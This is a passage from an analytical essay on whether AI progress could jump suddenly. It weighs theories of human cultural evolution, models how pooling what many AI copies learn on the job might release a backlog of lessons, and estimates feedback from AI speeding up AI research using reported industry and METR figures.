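If f is 0.90, the stock levels off at about 11 units. If f is 0.93, it levels off at 20, where each generation both loses and gains 1.4 units. But if f is 0.94, the stock never levels off. Even at 30 units, where growth is slowest, each generation loses 1.8 units and gains 1.9. The stock stays below 50 for more than 200 generations, then passes 1,000 within about 50 more.

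Improving copying by one percentage point thus turns a permanent plateau into accelerating growth, although the effect is small at first. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, and real growth would eventually run into other limits. Still, the calculation shows that a gradual change in transmission can have an abrupt effect, so human technology could have risen abruptly without an equally abrupt change in people.

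### Knowing what to try

Most models of culture treat new ideas as random variations, some of which happen to work. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) tests whether people instead use what they know about objects to come up with new ideas, for instance that sharp stones cut and long sticks make handles.

Innovation is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. In the game, players combine one to three items to make new ones, and each success gives them another item to use. With 10 items there are 285 combinations, with 20 there are 1,770, and with 50 there are over 23,000, but only a small fraction of them work.

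Yaman and colleagues had 1,243 people play this game alone or in groups of six. Half the conditions showed pictures of real objects. The other half had the same rules but showed abstract symbols, so players could not use what they knew about stones and branches. Groups that saw real objects discovered an estimated 70 percent more distinct items, roughly, than groups that saw symbols. Although their members could watch and copy one another, the groups that saw symbols discovered no more items than computer players that combined items at random.

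Copying was most useful to people who understood what they were copying. The advantage of having meaningful pictures rather than symbols grew as group members observed each other more. One likely reason is that a player who sees someone attach a sharp stone to a stick can guess that other blades need handles too, while a player who sees two symbols combined learns only that one recipe.

The experiment may exaggerate the value of prior knowledge, because the designers chose recipes that make sense in the real world. Common sense can mislead in a new field, and early chemists and physicists had to abandon much of it. But the result shows that a group can share discoveries freely and still make little progress when nobody has a good idea of what to try next.

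The experiment also bears on the dispute about Henrich's model, which assumes that people seek out the best teacher. When players looked at someone else's discoveries, they chose the top-scoring member of the group over 60 percent of the time. This supports the assumption, at least when a screen displays everyone's score, but foragers have to judge skill without seeing scores.

Yaman and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 individuals, each with a small neural network that learned which items played similar roles. Populations that combined this knowledge with copying from the most successful individual discovered about twice as many items as populations that only copied. Each newborn received its parent's network but had to find or copy the recipes again. This is more like a developer reusing a model's weights than a person teaching a child, though the results held up under other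 ways of passing knowledge between generations. The simulations suggest that, apart from the facts they contain, the main benefit of inherited weights may be a better sense of which experiments are worth trying.

### Kulveit's alternative to the wider channel

Pope attributes the human leap to the opening of a channel through which learning could build up between generations. Kulveit counters that this channel was never closed. Passing on more than genes is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved many times. Young animals imitate their parents and inherit useful microbes from them, hormones in the womb prepare them for conditions outside, and beavers take over dams that earlier generations built.

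Kulveit's most specific evidence is mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain. He takes this as a sign that monkeys have a large capacity for imitation. If they could pass on much more than they do, a lack of capacity cannot have held them back. Transmitting more may not have been worthwhile for them.

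However, the share of neurons is a poor measure of how much is passed on, and monkeys imitate far less than children do. A commenter cited comparisons from one of Henrich's books, in which four-year-old children did no better than young chimpanzees on many mental tests but far better when they could solve the task by imitation. Kulveit replied that humans have long been adapting to culture, so this difference may be a result of the leap and not its cause. The same caution applies to his own evidence from living monkeys.

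Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of a new kind of search, in which ideas spread, vary and compete somewhat as genes do, but much faster and across many brains at once. This search could discover things that no individual would, including fire, specialised work and trade.

This kind of search can begin abruptly. Let R be the average number of people each holder of an idea passes it to before dying or forgetting it. Starting with 100 holders, an R of 0.95 leaves fewer than one after 100 rounds, while an R of 1.05 produces about 13,000. Epidemics start the same way when a virus becomes slightly more contagious. Kulveit also imagines a short, 128-bit string that gives anyone who repeats it a large survival advantage. A species could have had plenty of capacity to transmit the string for millions of years and gained nothing, because nobody had yet come across it.

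If human history went this way, it gives less support to Pope's view that AI has no comparable barrier left to remove. Kulveit replies that a search among AI systems may not have started yet, even if the capacity for it already exists. He also thinks it is plainly wasteful that models lose what users teach them in conversation. His main conclusion is that we don't understand the human case well enough to use it as evidence for or against a sudden leap in AI.

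That conclusion seems right. His own explanation is less secure, because he offers culture as one of several possible causes, alongside fire, larger social groups and selection for less aggressive people. An explanation with that many possible causes fits the human past easily but predicts little about AI.

### What language changes

The most direct answer to Kulveit is that animals' other channels cannot carry general knowledge. Hormones can prepare a newborn for hunger, and imitation can teach it to crack a nut, but neither channel can convey what a distant river is like or why a trap failed. One commenter argued that culture takes off only when each generation passes on more of this knowledge than is lost through death, and that this is impossible without symbolic language.

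Kulveit replied that this supports his side, because language is a new code more than a larger supply of data, and a code can make an old channel much more useful. He compared it to a telephone line, which carries far more data with a modem at each end, although the wire is the same. He added that people have taught apes to sign, so ape brains may have been ready for language before apes had any. This last point is doubtful, because apes have learned many signs but have shown little evidence of grammar and have not used the signs to build up knowledge.

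Another commenter agreed that a better code was decisive but thought it had developed slowly, along with the brain and social life. They still expected a sharp leap in AI once models could communicate with each other more efficiently. In the tests with internal states, one model could send another facts without words, which gives this prediction some support, but so far the gains over ordinary text have been modest.

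The timing of human progress doesn't settle the matter. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If language was there from the start, it did not produce rapid growth for a very long time. One commenter stressed this delay, doubted that there had been a sharp turn before farming, and suggested that brains were still becoming better organised in the meantime. Another claimed that Neanderthal stone tools had not advanced in half a million years. That is too strong, since archaeologists have found some changes in Neanderthal technology, but progress was certainly slow.

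A long delay is compatible with both accounts. In the calculation with f = 0.94, knowledge grew slowly for over 200 generations after the threshold was crossed. A search that depended on finding the right idea could also have taken a long time to get going.

Pope replied to Kulveit that other explanations of the leap can still include his. He agreed that the learning lost at each death was only one necessary condition, along with a suitable environment and a willingness to learn from others. Kulveit objected that this made the claim harder to test. If every improvement in language, teaching or cooperation counts as a wider channel, Pope's account can explain any history and no longer shows that AI lacks something similar.

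### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test the claim about animals directly. They would teach one chimpanzee a five-step task in which each step earned extra food, then let a second learn by watching the first, a third by watching the second, and so on through ten handovers. If each step had a 90 percent chance of surviving each handover, an average of 1.7 steps would remain. With a 99 percent chance, 4.5 would remain.

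If the chimpanzees lost most of the steps despite the rewards, poor transmission would be a serious limit, as Pope's account requires. If they kept nearly all of the steps but never added any, transmission would be good enough, and they would lack something else needed for progress. The researchers would need to repeat the test with several tasks, since a skill that uses familiar movements may be much easier to pass on.

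Archaeologists could help decide between Pope's and Kulveit's accounts by working out the order of events. Pope's fits best if tools improved as teaching and language improved, while Kulveit's fits best if people who could already talk and teach made little progress for a long time, then progressed quickly without any change in their brains. Language leaves no fossils, so the evidence would be indirect, such as tools too difficult to learn without instruction. Researchers would also have to separate these effects from those of changes in climate and population. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests that conditions outside any one culture mattered.

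An experiment with people could separate the effects of channel size and code quality. Groups would play the combination game with abstract symbols, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. After each round, new players would replace the old ones and receive only a short message from them. With 10 items available, naming one of the 285 combinations takes about 8 bits.

Some groups would get steadily longer messages. Others would keep the same number of bits but receive a code with names for kinds of item. If ten items act as blades and ten as handles, a player could then pass on the rule that any blade goes with any handle. That rule covers 100 recipes but takes up about as much space as one. The researchers would measure how many discoveries each group had made after 20 generations.

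If longer messages produced most of the gain, that would support Pope's emphasis on how much people can pass on. If longer messages did little until players had the code, and discoveries then rose sharply, Kulveit would have a clear example of a leap without an increase in message length. Repeating the experiment with AI agents would show whether they invent such codes themselves or still depend on codes from people.

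## Whether pooled learning would make AI progress jump

Suppose developers learn to merge what copies of an AI system learn at work without losing much of it. AI progress could then jump if pooling delivered a large stock of unused lessons at once, or if it made AI systems so good at AI research that each advance sped up the next. The size of that stock depends on how often one copy learns something the others haven't.

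### How many new lessons extra copies bring

Copies doing the same job mostly meet the same situations. A customer-service agent might handle a refund every hour, but a parcel addressed to a closed embassy only once in ten years. A simple way to describe this is a *power law*. Number the situations from most to least common, and let the share of encounters that involve situation i be

pᵢ = 0.61 / i²,

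where 0.61 makes the shares add up to 1. The second most common situation then comes up a quarter as often as the most common, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

If the copies have M encounters between them, they should meet situation i about 0.61M/i² times. This is above 1 only when i is below √(0.61M), so the copies will have met most situations below that cutoff and few of the rarer ones. The number of different situations they meet therefore grows with the square root of M. A fuller calculation gives 1.38√M, which is 138 after 10,000 encounters and 1,382 after a million. If one encounter is enough to learn a lesson, 100 times as many copies learn ten times as many lessons.

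The result depends on how quickly situations get rarer.

| Frequency of situation i falls as | Lessons grow as | Lessons from 100 times the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i^1.1 | M^0.91 | 66 times as many |
| 1/i^1.5 | M^0.67 | 22 times |
| 1/i² | M^0.5 | 10 times |
| 1/i³ | M^0.33 | 5 times |

Nobody has published such exponents for real jobs. In the long run, even the last row grows faster than the logarithm in Henrich's model, because merging keeps what every copy learned, not just the best copy's result.

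In his December 2025 essay, Patel guessed that returns would diminish in roughly this way. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests the benefit may follow a power law in the number of copies. If the number of distinct lessons grew with the square root of the number of copies, the last thousand of a million copies would add 1.6 percent as many new lessons as the first thousand.

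But rare lessons can be worth more than you would expect from their number. In the same model, the chance that the next situation is new is about 0.69/√M. Suppose a project involves 100 situations in a row, and an agent fails if any of them is new to it.

| Encounters pooled so far | Chance that the next situation is new | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
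| 10,000 | 0.69 percent | 50 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 percent | 93 percent |

As the number of lessons rises tenfold at each step, the agent goes from almost never finishing a project to finishing half of them, then more than nine in ten. A company that could hand over whole projects only to a reliable agent would see the agent's value rise suddenly. Real agents can reason through some unfamiliar situations or ask for help, so the change would be less abrupt than in the table.

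### Releasing a backlog

If 10,000 copies worked in the same job for a year, each with 100 encounters a month, and shared nothing, each copy would learn about 48 lessons. If the company had kept records of all 12 million encounters and then found a way to pool them, every copy would suddenly have about 4,790 lessons, roughly a hundred times as many.

Over the following year, the pooled copies add another 1,980 lessons. A copy working alone would have added 20, so the rate of learning also rises about a hundredfold. But the single update added more than twice as many lessons as the year after it. Someone watching from outside would see a jump, followed by progress that was faster than before the jump but slowing down.

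The backlog would be much smaller if the company had already trained on some of its records. With square-root growth, a random quarter of the records contains half of the lessons, so a company that had already trained on that quarter would only double its stock of lessons by pooling the rest. A company that had trained on 1 percent would multiply its stock by ten. Regular retraining on work data, as Tesla does with data from its cars, leaves fewer lessons for a later breakthrough to add. So does any rule or contract that prevents a company from keeping its customers' records.

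The backlog would be larger if the copies had worked in many different jobs. If the same 10,000 copies were spread over 100 occupations with no lessons in common, together they would learn about 47,900 lessons in the year, ten times as many as in one occupation. The merged model would have a thousand times as many lessons as any single copy, but in any one occupation it would have only ten times as many as a copy that had worked there. The gain in each occupation would be larger if lessons from one job also helped in others.

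All of this assumes that pooling starts to work on a particular day. If early methods recover only a small part of what the copies have learned and later ones recover more, the backlog will be pooled in stages. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over five years is 2.5-fold a year, and over ten years it is 1.6-fold a year. Progress at either rate would be extremely fast, but it would not come in a single jump.

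### Why Patel came to expect a gradual arrival

In June 2025 Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" once continual learning worked. By December he thought there would be no single moment when it started to work. He compares it to learning from the context window, which GPT-3 showed was possible and powerful in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since. He expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

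For the same reason, Patel does not expect the first company with a working method to pull far ahead of the others. Rivals would see from the product roughly how the method worked and copy it. He notes that earlier advantages that were supposed to be self-reinforcing, such as data from chatbot users, have done little to reduce competition. He accepts that a complete solution appearing suddenly would be decisive, but does not think it will happen that way.

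The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because a technology can arrive in stages and still become far more valuable when it passes a threshold, as in the table of projects. Between the two, Patel changed his view of how the method will arrive. Progress so far fits the later essay better, because most products in 2026 saved notes without changing the model's weights.

One reader of Patel's essay replied that automated AI research could shorten this schedule, perhaps fitting 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3. The reader also suggested that a group of AI agents could learn new jobs faster than people even if it needed 1,000 times as much data, because tens of thousands of copies could gather the data and arrange their own training. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because there aren't 1,000 different wars for 1,000 copies to learn from.

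### How large past steps in AI have been

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The largest single step in the index up to June 2026 came in December 2024, when o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, raised the top score by 6.1 points. That is five months of progress at the later rate of about 15 points a year, or almost two years at the slower rate of 2023 to mid-2024. Both are far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires to call a step a discontinuity.

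The ten-year standard is demanding in a field that moves this fast, because meeting it would take a step of 150 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.8 only 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and is much less capable. A sudden gain of 16 points would overturn many companies' plans, even though it would not count as a discontinuity.

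Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how the index responds to computing power, which gives a rough idea of what pooling might add. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. In the earlier example, a company that learned from everything its model did in use raised its effective training elevenfold. That would be worth

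6.5 × ln 11 ≈ 15.6 points.

That is about a year of progress at the recent rate, and two and a half times the step that came with o1. The estimate could be too high because much of the work that copies do is repetitive. It could also be too low because the index is built from tests, and a model that learned a hundred thousand details of real jobs might improve much more at those jobs than on any test.

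### How often other technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, in the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, ten events each put at least one trend clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier course. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such jump. The researchers had chosen many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the study.

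Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of the trend.

The history of Atlantic crossings shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. Crossing the ocean at that speed would have put it only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes lacked the range, so ships kept the record while planes got faster. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so 16 years of improvement in planes showed up in the record at once. What AI systems learn separately could build up in the same way and produce a jump once it can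 be merged.

Grace points out that people could have predicted a similar jump, the arrival of intercontinental missiles in 1957. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and any ballistic missile that can cross an ocean must travel many times faster than a plane. Other jumps had different causes. Nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics and an enormous budget. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have existed mainly because its designer wanted to build it, and it lost money for years.

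Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in other measures. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including less certain jumps, while all other trends averaged 0.7. If AI follows the same pattern, a score for one skill, such as remembering a customer's preferences, is more likely to jump than a broad index or a company's total output.

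A jump often came with a lasting change in speed. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance above 90 kelvin, when theory had seemed to rule this out above about 30. By 1988 the record was 125. But a jump doesn't always bring a lasting change. Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in speed a quick observation that needs checking.

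### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Pooling could also cause a jump indirectly, by producing models that are better at AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based this figure on its internal messages and documents, and found no area in which Claude operated without people.

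AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. In a risk report the month before, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own. Agents were succeeding at harder tasks than in January, but people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

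Speeding up one part of research leaves the other parts as slow as before. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time. If AI makes that half eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast overall, and it would be only twice as fast if AI wrote the code instantly.

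Researchers disagree about how much more Anthropic's staff now get done. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, argued that if the new code is as good as the old, each researcher must be more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate and Anthropic's could both be right, because research also needs computing power. If half of progress depends on computing power, as Forethought assumed, doubling everyone's productivity makes progress about 1.4 times faster.

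### When the feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × 6.5.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

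Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The researchers think this figure is very likely too high. The benefit was close to zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain over the 16 points since then is 9 percent per point, compounded.

Below the threshold, feedback still enlarges gains from other sources, including pooling. If the product is 0.56, a one-point gain eventually leads to another 0.56 points through better research, then 0.56² and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 points. The table shows how this total depends on the true increase in productivity over the 16 points, if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

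| Increase in research productivity | Increase per point | Strength of feedback | Eventual result of a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 percent | 0.28 | 1.4 points |
| 4-fold | 9 percent | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 8-fold | 14 percent | 0.84 | 6.4 points |
| 12-fold | 17 percent | 1.01 | No limit while the feedback stays this strong |

A 15.6-point gain from pooling would thus grow to about 36 points if the engineers were right, and to about 22 if they were only twice as productive. The extra points would come gradually after the jump, as researchers used the better models to make faster progress.

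These numbers depend heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent per point, which the engineers' 9 percent would exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for determining which side of the threshold they are on.

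Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can improve and half from steps it can't. Making the first half free would only double overall efficiency, and progress would then slow again. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also consider a case in which AI becomes much better at improving its own algorithms but not at most other work, perhaps because it lacks the data. Progress would then accelerate, but people outside AI and other fields where results are easy to check might notice little of it.

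*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that picks only the lowest apples. When a company first uses such an agent, the agent quickly finds all the improvements within its reach, much as pooling would release a backlog. After that, the company has to wait for a more capable agent or for people to find new ideas.

One METR experiment tested AI models on a task where people had already found most of the easy improvements. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours of work, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces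 a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the models made only small contributions.

Two of the economists behind the feedback model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that an acceleration could end early for many reasons, but none of the evidence is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 percent.

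### Signs that a jump is under way

The earliest sign of a jump would be a growing stock of experience that companies had saved but not used, and merging methods that lost less skill each year. A company could publish how many hours its agents had worked, what share of the records from that work it had trained on, and how much of each specialist's skill survived a merge. If agents had worked for billions of hours, developers had trained on 1 percent of the records, and losses from merging were falling quickly, a jump would be as predictable as the one in 1957.

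Companies could also test how quickly the benefit of adding more copies shrinks. They could train one version of a model on the experience of 1,000 copies and another on that of 100,000, then compare how often each failed in situations new to both. If the second version failed a tenth as often, the result would match the square-root model. If it failed a fiftieth as often, pooling would be far more powerful than Patel expects.

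A jump in general ability would show up as a gain of 15 points or more on the index in a single release, without anything like a tenfold increase in training computation. Researchers would look for similar gains in ordinary jobs to rule out a model that had only been trained to do well on the tests. Progress could also speed up lastingly without any single release standing out. The index now rises by about 4 points a quarter, so a rise of 8 points a quarter for a full year would mean that progress had doubled in speed.

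The most useful evidence about feedback would come from an experiment inside an AI company. The company would randomly choose some research teams to keep the previous model for three months while the others used the new one, and would give all teams the same computing power. If the new model scored two points higher and the teams using it made 10 percent more progress, feedback would be 5 percent per point, well below the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. If those teams made 35 percent more progress, and the next few models brought similar gains, AI research would be close to sustaining its own acceleration.

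The next few updates after a jump would show whether it came from a backlog. In the example with 10,000 copies, pooling adds about 195 new lessons in the first month after the release and about 140 in the twelfth. If each month's gain instead grew while a company kept the number of copies and their jobs the same, its models would be getting better at learning.
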